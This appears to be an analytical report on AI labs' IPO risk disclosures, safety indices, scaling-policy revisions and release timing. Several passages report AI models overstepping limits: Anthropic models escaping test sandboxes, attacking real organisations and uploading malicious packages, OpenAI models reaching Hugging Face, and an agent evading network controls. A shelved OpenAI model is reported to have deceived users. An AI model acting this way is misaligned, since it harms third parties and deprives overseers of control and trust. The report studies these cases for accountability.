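
Zhipu's warning on misuse mentions bias, privacy and lost public confidence, but not weapons or loss of control. Zhipu also warns that artificial general intelligence might never arrive and that the company's investment in it would be wasted. Anthropic warns of that kind of commercial failure too, but also of what might happen if the technology works.

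Zhipu gave investors no way to estimate the cost of somebody misusing its models, but it was very exact about other matters. It told them that it had not registered 14 of its 18 office leases and could be fined between 1,000 and 10,000 yuan for each, or at most 140,000 yuan (roughly $20,000) in total.

MiniMax also gave details about a risk that had already led to a lawsuit. Its draft prospectus describes a suit by film studios, including Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, over its video generator, Hailuo AI. The studios claim that MiniMax copied well-known characters itself and knew that its users could do so too.

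The export controls on Zhipu, MiniMax's lawsuit and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon were all public before the companies wrote about them, so the disclosures revealed little new information. Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins is more unusual because it concerns what the models themselves did, but Anthropic had already published reports on those incidents.

Zhipu was a much smaller company than Anthropic, it listed ten months earlier, and its models may not have had the abilities that Anthropic described. It also wrote its prospectus for a different exchange, under Chinese rules that make AI providers responsible for the content they generate. Any of these differences could explain why its lawyers concentrated on other risks, so the contrast doesn't show that Zhipu was hiding something.

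### Three readings of Anthropic's text

Nolan called Anthropic's warnings "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company about to go public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called them unusually exhaustive. But Mowshowitz concluded from the same document that Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot".

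They disagree partly because they compare Anthropic's warnings with different things. The warnings are extraordinary compared with those of ordinary companies, which warn about competitors and the economy, but mild compared with what Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and a reader could not guess a figure close to that from the sentence in the prospectus.

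Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The wording supports him. Anthropic wrote "We believe" when it predicted that AI would transform the whole economy, but "Concerns have been raised" when it described the threat to humanity. Nolan pointed out that the same sentence includes the words "within our organization", so the company at least acknowledges that some of those concerned work there. The criticism applies less well to the passage on weapons, where Anthropic wrote plainly about what "our most capable models have demonstrated".

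Lawyers have a reason to prefer saying that concerns have been raised to stating what the company believes. Anthropic can easily prove that people have raised concerns, but if it stated its own belief about the danger, investors could ask what evidence it had and whether it had left any out. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can be misleading if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion.

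Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This would matter even to investors with no interest in safety, because a company prepared to give up a profitable product is a different investment from one that is not. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 describes the company's duties as a public benefit corporation, but does not indicate how much profit the directors would sacrifice.

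Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects instead that Anthropic listed harms such as job losses and rogue AI agents only as possible costs to itself, and left out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", which would cover who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

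Some of his examples do not fit Anthropic well, including two that did not involve its products: a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content. He also judged the prospectus against a register of AI harms that he built himself. But his main point follows from the materiality test, which leaves out most external costs. Even Anthropic's passages on catastrophe usually ended with the effect on its business.

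### What Anthropic had already published

Anthropic discussed catastrophic risks publicly before its listing. In December 2023 its co-founder Jared Kaplan submitted a statement to a US Senate forum on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" (Kaplan (2023), *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). The company has since published long safety reports, which differ from the prospectus mainly in their method of argument.

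Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) examined whether the company's models might sabotage its work. It set out how that could happen, described what the models could do, and made numbered claims about why the risk was limited. One was that the models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own, although they showed some misalignment in particular contexts. An outside researcher can dispute such a claim by producing a counterexample, but no counterexample can refute a warning that models "could" cause harm.

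The prospectus sometimes sounds more alarming than the safety reports. In August, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would contribute to chemical or biological weapons as low, although it was very uncertain about novel weapons, according to a summary on the investment site Webull. It also disclosed that models had once run without the required biological safeguards. The company warned investors in the prospectus that its models could give weapon makers meaningful help. The low rating and the warning can both be true, because a model may have a dangerous ability that few people can exploit. An investor who saw only the warning would probably think the risk was higher than Anthropic rated it.

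Anthropic judged the break-ins more harshly in its safety publication than in what it told investors. It told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, it had also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Someone who knew only the first finding might conclude that the models had behaved well and the tests had been set up badly.

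Public remarks can be more precise than prospectuses or annual reports. According to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents led by AI might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. The passages on autonomous AI in the prospectus are much vaguer and give no timetable.

The safety reports are also an imperfect standard for comparison. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he takes such documents seriously but no longer literally, because he expects a lab to change or work around a risk threshold if a model that seems harmless crosses it. Still, people who followed Anthropic were already familiar with most of what it told investors about dangerous AI. The listing brought those warnings to a larger audience and attached legal liability to them.

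### Thirty thousand annual reports

Companies that are already listed have to update their risk factors every year. The largest study of what they write about AI, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 30,000 annual reports for 2020 to 2024 from over 7,000 US-listed companies. It searched the reports for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot", and recorded whether each appeared in the section on risks or the one describing the business.

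In 2020, 4% of companies mentioned AI as a risk. By 2024, 43% did, about seven times the share in 2022. But the average was only 2.7 different sentences per company, and many companies seem to have added them defensively. About 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk section but not in their business description, while only 7% did the reverse.

The researchers checked 385 search matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. They did not measure how many relevant passages the search missed. It would have missed a report that mentioned only "large language models", for example, so the true figures may be slightly higher.

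Two researchers read 444 sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 companies to see what the companies were disclosing. The sample included the ten largest technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 more that had just started mentioning AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. The researchers labelled the sentences separately and agreed between 82% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the category.

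Companies most often warned of legal and competitive risks, such as new regulations, copyright lawsuits and falling behind their rivals. Many also mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and unreliable systems, but often in terms that could apply to almost any company. The large technology companies tended to attribute harm to other people who might misuse their models, and seldom acknowledged their own part in building them. Meta, for example, warned that it "may not have insight into, or control over" how third parties used its AI.

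None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, or job losses or environmental harm caused by AI. The sample included Alphabet, whose Google DeepMind lab had published a safety framework about dangerous capabilities in May 2024. So a listed company can study a danger seriously and still leave it out of its annual report, perhaps because its lawyers don't think it is material. This is fairly strong evidence that a listing by itself doesn't make an AI developer discuss its most serious risks with investors. Anthropic's prospectus is a clear exception, but the company was already unusually vocal about these risks before it listed.

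The study's fifty companies are too few to represent 7,000. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also had no systematic way to measure how generic a sentence was, so their finding about generic language rests on their own reading. Because every company was already listed, the study can't show how a listing changes disclosure. The rise after 2022 has at least two plausible causes. ChatGPT had made AI a concern for ordinary businesses, and the SEC had begun warning companies about "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about their use of AI.

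### Why a longer warning can contain less information

Section 11 is strict enough that a company's lawyers include any risk whose absence might later look like an omission. Leaving one out could cost the company billions of dollars, and adding it takes only a paragraph. A specific warning can also protect the company's optimistic statements, because courts may dismiss a claim over a failed forecast if the company clearly explained how the forecast could fail.

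Investors learn very little from a warning that nearly every company gives. Suppose 10% of AI labs have a serious hidden flaw in their safety testing. All of those labs warn that their tests may be inadequate, and so do 95% of the other labs, because their lawyers advise it. About 10.5% of the labs that give the warning then have the flaw, barely more than the 10% of all labs that do.

Chance of a flaw after a warning = 10% ÷ (10% + 90% × 95%) ≈ 10.5%

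The warning has barely changed an investor's estimate of the chance of a flaw. If only 20% of the sound labs gave the same warning, it would be far more informative, and the estimate would rise to about 36%.

To limit this problem, SEC rules discourage listing risks that could apply to any company, and require a summary of no more than two pages when the risk factors exceed 15 pages. SEC staff have also long asked companies to remove reassuring language from risk factors, so that descriptions of precautions do not obscure the danger. This makes each warning clearer, but investors learn little there about how well the safeguards work.

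Legal caution may also affect what a lab publishes outside its prospectus. Chakravorti noticed that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". After an accident, a lawyer could use an old safety report to show that the company knew about the danger. That gives a company a reason to write broad warnings in its prospectus and fewer detailed ones in its research. But Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that the duty to set out risks clearly was one of the great things about American capital markets. His argument is strongest for the parts of Anthropic's filing that describe actual events.

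Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recommend more specific SEC rules for AI, particularly for the companies that develop it. The SEC has already written such rules for cybersecurity. Companies wrote more about cyber risks after it issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures got better. In 2023 the SEC adopted stricter rules that require companies to explain how they manage those risks. An equivalent rule for AI could require a lab to report which safety tests it ran and what it did about the failures, although the SEC is currently trying to loosen its disclosure rules.

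## Safety reports and commitments tracked over time

Anthropic has published only one prospectus, so nobody can compare its warnings with an earlier year's. Anthropic and its rivals have been publishing safety reports for longer. Two groups have scored these companies several times since 2023, while most of the companies were raising far more money than before. If outside capital makes labs less open, scores should have fallen as the money came in, especially at the labs that depend on it.

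### How the two indices work

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies publish about their main AI model. Researchers at Stanford and other universities write 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it discloses enough about. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators for what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. The rest cover the model itself, including its risks and tests, and how people use it.

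Companies can write their own reports for the researchers to score and respond before the scores become final. Seven of the 13 companies wrote one in 2025. Anthropic didn't, so the researchers compiled its answers from public documents. This may have lowered its score, because companies that write their own reports score considerably higher.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they do as well as what they publish. Staff at the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then grade each company from A to F in every domain, weighting the indicators as they choose, and the institute averages their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. The panel has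 also changed since the first edition, so a company's grade can fall because a new expert is stricter.

On a few of its indicators, the institute gives companies credit for agreeing with it. One measures whether they endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another whether they answered its survey.

The table groups the companies by their ownership in December 2026. Zhipu appears in the index as Z.ai, its newer name.

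| Company | Ownership | Transparency 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Safety, Dec 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Already listed | 40 | 47 | 41 | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | Already listed | 54 | 60 | 31 | F | D | D | D+ |
| Amazon | Already listed | 12 | 41 | 39 | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | Already listed | – | – | 26 | – | – | D- | D- |
| Anthropic | Listed in 2026 | 36 | 51 | 46 | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
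| xAI | Listed in 2026, through SpaceX | – | – | 14 | D- | D | D | F |
| Zhipu | Listed in 2026 | – | – | – | D | F | D | D- |
| OpenAI | Private | 48 | 49 | 35 | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| DeepSeek | Private | – | – | 32 | – | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Private | – | 55 | 18 | – | – | – | F |

### Whether openness fell as the money came in

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall came from a change in which companies were scored, as xAI and two Chinese developers were included for the first time. Among the six companies scored in all three years, the average went from 36 to 54 and then to 43, a drop of 11 points instead of 17.

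The researchers also rewrote many of the indicators for 2025, so some companies may have lost points without publishing any less. Scores in 2024 had been raised by reports that companies submitted for the first time that year, which revealed new information on 16.6 indicators on average. But part of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

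The companies that needed the most outside money did not lose the most points. Anthropic raised more than $16 billion in the year before the 2025 edition and lost five points. OpenAI, which announced a $40 billion round in March 2025, lost 14. Meta lost 29, although it has been listed since 2012 and pays for much of its AI work with advertising revenue.

A company's customers seem to affect its transparency score more than its ownership does. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 68 points in 2025, against 29 for the other nine companies. Two of the four are listed and two are private. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy. Stanford HAI, the university institute that announced the results, concluded that scores mostly depended on how much each company chose to prioritise transparency, and that the industry as a whole had little incentive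 either way.

The safety index gives these average scores for the nine companies it covered in summer 2026, on a scale where a C is worth 2 points and a D is worth 1:

Already listed (Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba) = 1.40

Listed in 2026 (Anthropic, xAI, Zhipu) = 1.40

Still private (OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral) = 1.03

The private companies' lower average could be due to chance, since 23 of the 84 possible groups of three from the nine companies (27%) average 1.03 or less. Removing one company can also change the result. Without Anthropic, the average for the companies that listed in 2026 drops to 0.77.

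These averages can't show the effect of a listing, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before SpaceX or Anthropic had listed. Only Zhipu has scores from both before and after its listing, and its score fell from 1.12 to 0.88. Over the same period, DeepSeek, which stayed private, fell from 1.02 to 0.47, and Alibaba, which had been listed for years, fell from 0.98 to 0.87. Zhipu's decline was between the other two, so there's no sign that its listing made a difference, though one company is hardly enough to show an effect. The institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which may have lowered several scores.

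The letter grades can make small changes look important. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, crossing the 2.3 boundary. Anthropic's score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66, even though the company had withdrawn its best-known safety promise between the two scores. With 37 indicators, one broken or weakened commitment has little effect on the total, so it helps to follow Anthropic's promise through the company's own documents.

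### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote in September 2023 that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. In the second version, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024).

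Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Reports that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause are broadly right, but the new policy still commits it to delay in two situations. Both apply when Anthropic builds a "highly capable" model before its safeguards are ready. It defined such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if there is strong evidence that every competitor with one has good safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. It may go ahead if a careless rival is close behind, which is also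 when a pause would lose it the most business.

Anthropic has added some checks that make a decision to proceed more visible but don't prevent it. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted.

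The table compares each version with the money Anthropic was raising at about the same time.

| Version | Change to commitments | Financing nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | Amazon announces up to $4 billion six days later |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Keeps the promise; allows six months between full tests instead of three | Amazon adds $4 billion in November |
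| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds danger thresholds; stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance | $3.5 billion round four weeks earlier |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Requires less protection against theft by insiders | $2.5 billion credit line two days later |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Makes delay depend on competitors | $30 billion round twelve days earlier |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Clarify that Anthropic may still choose to pause; let the trust approve outside reviewers | $65 billion round two days after 3.3 |
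| 3.4, July 2026 | Guarantees full Risk Reports to at least 200 staff instead of all staff with regular clearance | Draft S-1 five weeks earlier |

Anthropic weakened its promise less than two weeks after selling $30 billion of shares, but the timing is poor evidence that investors caused the change. Anthropic has raised money so often that almost any change to the policy would fall close to a funding round. It had also made the promise six days before announcing a deal that was even more important given its size at the time.

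Not every later change weakened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the trust new powers a month before the draft S-1. In version 3.4, Anthropic reduced the number of employees guaranteed an unredacted report, citing the company's growth and the need to protect sensitive information, but it also required itself to disclose when it had redacted the public version. Version 3.4 was still in force as of December 2, according to Anthropic (2026).

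### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the company had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it would need for future models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a study in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "currently not possible".

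Anthropic also argued that if careful labs paused, careless ones would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company had also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider. Anthropic did not mention investors in either explanation.

These reasons are plausible, but most were foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and no guarantee that governments would act. A promise to pause is most useful when keeping it would require giving up a lot. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it stopped and less careful labs went on, had not yet happened. This means it changed the rule before it had to give up much to follow it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that many close observers believed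 the company had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted such promises from labs at all.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the company released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. It objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds with looser descriptions. At that time, 16 months before version 3.0, Anthropic was much smaller and a listing was a distant prospect. In July 2025 SaferAI rated Anthropic at 35%, the highest of the companies it assessed, but it had changed its method, so the two scores aren't comparable.

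Investors may still have had an indirect influence. They had invested in a company they expected to stay at the frontier, and an unconditional pause could have made it fall behind. But Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, at an obvious commercial cost, so it was not simply maximizing short-term revenue.

### The same change at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar change ten months before Anthropic. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it said it would not release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, or keep developing one whose risk remained above "high". The April 2025 version, published two weeks after OpenAI announced its $40 billion funding round, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that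 the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In a February 2025 update, it wrote that following its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Google had been publicly traded for two decades by then and could pay for DeepMind's work from its profits.

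The two companies have also strengthened parts of their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with strong external testing and Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company. It criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisers, and said it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement.

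The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had built a replacement. Two of the companies had been listed for more than a decade, and the other two were private when they made the change. Competition therefore seems to explain the weaker pledges better than a stock market listing does, though the two are hard to separate completely because investors supply the money that lets labs compete.

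### Four incidents disclosed before the listing

Anthropic discovered the break-ins in the summer of 2026, while SEC staff were privately reviewing its draft S-1. It later included them in its risk factors, even though the planned listing may have given it a reason to hide bad news.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it reported on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations it had managed to contact by then hadn't noticed the intrusions. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour.

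Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access. In September, it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In experiments, the model that had uploaded the package kept attacking even when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

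The September report also added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, read transcripts and interview employees. A company trying to protect its share price could have left the July explanation unchanged.

California's law does not seem to have required any of this. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Lawmakers narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm during the bill's passage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. A state official testified in August that OpenAI's much larger hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site,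 reported that the law didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

Securities law would probably have led Anthropic to disclose some of the facts eventually, but the company could have waited until its public S-1 in late October and written a paragraph. Anthropic also published a long analysis of the models' reasoning and the full transcript of the worst case, neither of which securities law required.

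The disclosure had downsides for Anthropic. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). California lawmakers questioned its representatives at a hearing on August 10 (Daily Journal, 2026). The organisations whose systems it entered might sue, and customers might hesitate. The largest possible effect was on the public offering. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the shares it sold, so every 1% off the price would have cost it about $916 million, though nobody can tell whether the incidents lowered the price at all.

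Staying silent would also have been risky. Anthropic had to warn the affected organisations, and any of them could have told the press. A leak in November, during the offering, would have done far more damage than an announcement in July. OpenAI had already published, so people were bound to ask other labs whether they had checked. This resembles the unravelling argument, in which a company's silence looks worse once another company has disclosed.

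Some people saw the disclosure as advertising, since a model that can break into companies is clearly capable. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quoted an analyst who mockingly summed up Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Advertising explains the July announcement better than the September report, in which Anthropic admitted to worse behaviour and to a mistake in its analysis. These disclosures are good evidence that preparing to list does not always stop a lab from publishing damaging information, although Anthropic might have published more if it had not been about to sell shares.

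On November 30, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei said it had voluntarily delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have approved of the caution, but rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also spread over the weekend, so the rise is weak evidence that shareholders reward a pause.

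## When models are released or held back

Labs have several times put off work or a launch over safety, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run. Release dates are a sensible place to look for pressure from investors, because a delay costs revenue straight away and anyone can see when a model comes out. The reasons for the timing are harder to see, because most of what the public knows about them comes from anonymous employees, who may have a grievance, or from the company, which wants to look responsible.

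### Shorter tests at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations and interpret images. Two months later, the Washington Post, citing three anonymous people familiar with the events, reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet that date. One insider told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

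The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which began the next day. This commercial pressure came from a rival rather than an investor. OpenAI still capped its investors' profits at the time, and a nonprofit board was formally in charge, but neither prevented the rush.

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that testers now had days to examine a new model, whereas some had been given months for GPT-4. They blamed competition. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which is plausible, since software can do in a day what once took people weeks. But the complaint doesn't rest on anonymous sources alone, because METR, an independent evaluator, wrote publicly that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. Days after the newspaper's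 report, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if rivals released risky models. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) attributed this change to the same competitive pressure.

### A late model card from a listed company

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a system card, which Google calls a model card. It called the release experimental and told the news site TechCrunch that the card would follow once the model was generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the launch, and outside experts complained that the card left out important details. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge it had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

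This case can be checked from two public dates, without relying on an insider's memory. Being listed clearly didn't make Google publish promptly. It's also hard to blame shareholders for the delay, because OpenAI, a private company, had taken 87 days to publish the card for GPT-4o.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

Two years after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI was announcing delays. The first push came from the Trump administration, which in June 2026 asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one by one, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

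On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, the top level in its safety framework, and that it would slow the model's development. It gave the news first to Axios, which reported it in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official confirmed that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from their scores, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. It wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays",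 but gave no dollar figure.

OpenAI had to keep its staff happy as well as its investors. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. He expected the length of such efforts to depend partly on "market pressures".

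GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only trusted testers got the strongest hacking features. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* had asked whether OpenAI would keep to the delay under commercial pressure. The 27-day gap doesn't answer that question, because OpenAI may have finished the safeguards in that time or may have hurried.

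A clearer case followed on September 28, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Reuters also carried the story. The sourcing is better than in 2024, because a named executive gave the reason and a newspaper had found out independently. But OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the newspaper reported it, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have announced it anyway.

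OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors in the month it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and a better model would have helped it raise the money. This is decent evidence that a lab's need for money doesn't always decide what it releases. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling the model. GPT-6 Astra had been out for 25 days, and OpenAI had followed it with two more models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the cancelled model in November. OpenAI was also so short of computing power in September that it had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, and a company that can't serve more customers loses less by delaying a model that would attract them. A lab that cared only about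 profit might also have shelved the model, because an assistant that deceives its users is a bad product.

On September 20, an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

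OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. A model must now pass one safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work and another before public release. OpenAI has since said that its pauses hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has a reason to stress this, because it wants rules that would bind its rivals too. In September, its policy chief called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

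### Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic has dealt with dangerous abilities mainly by limiting who can use a model. According to MacRumors (2026), it offers Mythos, its strongest model for finding software flaws, only to selected companies because the model could also exploit those flaws. In June it released a safer version, and Dianne Penn, a head of product, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". On September 1 it launched Claude Fable 5.1 for general use but kept Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

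Anthropic gives up some sales by restricting Mythos. Its investors may not mind much, since the company may be able to charge a high price for a model that only large companies can get, and it still sells Fable to everyone else.

In August, Anthropic looked less cautious than OpenAI. Four days before OpenAI described its training pause, Anthropic said that it would not need one if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Plans to list can't explain the difference, because the SEC was reviewing draft S-1s from both companies at the time. OpenAI had just found that its safeguards weren't good enough, while Anthropic thought its own were.

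Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the month of its listing. They came between two and three months after the previous versions, which is no faster than the company's usual pace, although the timing invites suspicion because investors like to see a new product around the time they buy shares.

### Launches near funding rounds

The table lists some well-known launches alongside the nearest event in which the company raised money or prepared to. A dash marks a system card whose date is uncertain.

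| Launch | Model | Nearest financing event | Wait for system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o | Staff share sale, about three months earlier | 87 days |
| February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $3.5 billion round, 7 days later | None |
| March 25, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No share sale; Google already listed | About three weeks |
| April 14, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | $40 billion round, 14 days earlier | Never published |
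| April 16, 2025 | o3 | $40 billion round, 16 days earlier | None |
| May 22, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $2.5 billion credit line, 6 days earlier | None |
| July 9, 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | $10 billion of debt and shares, about a week earlier | 42 days |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | $8.3 billion from investors, 6 days earlier | None |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Disney agrees to invest $1 billion, same day | None |
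| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $30 billion round, 7 days later | None |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | Public S-1, 55 days later | – |
| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Seeking $30 billion, same month | – |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Listing, same month | – |

Eight of these launches came within 16 days of a financing event, which looks damning until one works out how often it would happen by accident. Suppose a company launches a major model every 60 days. No date can then be more than 30 days from a launch, so every funding round will have one within a month. Closer matches are common too:

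Chance that a given round falls within a week of a launch = 14 ÷ 60 ≈ 23%
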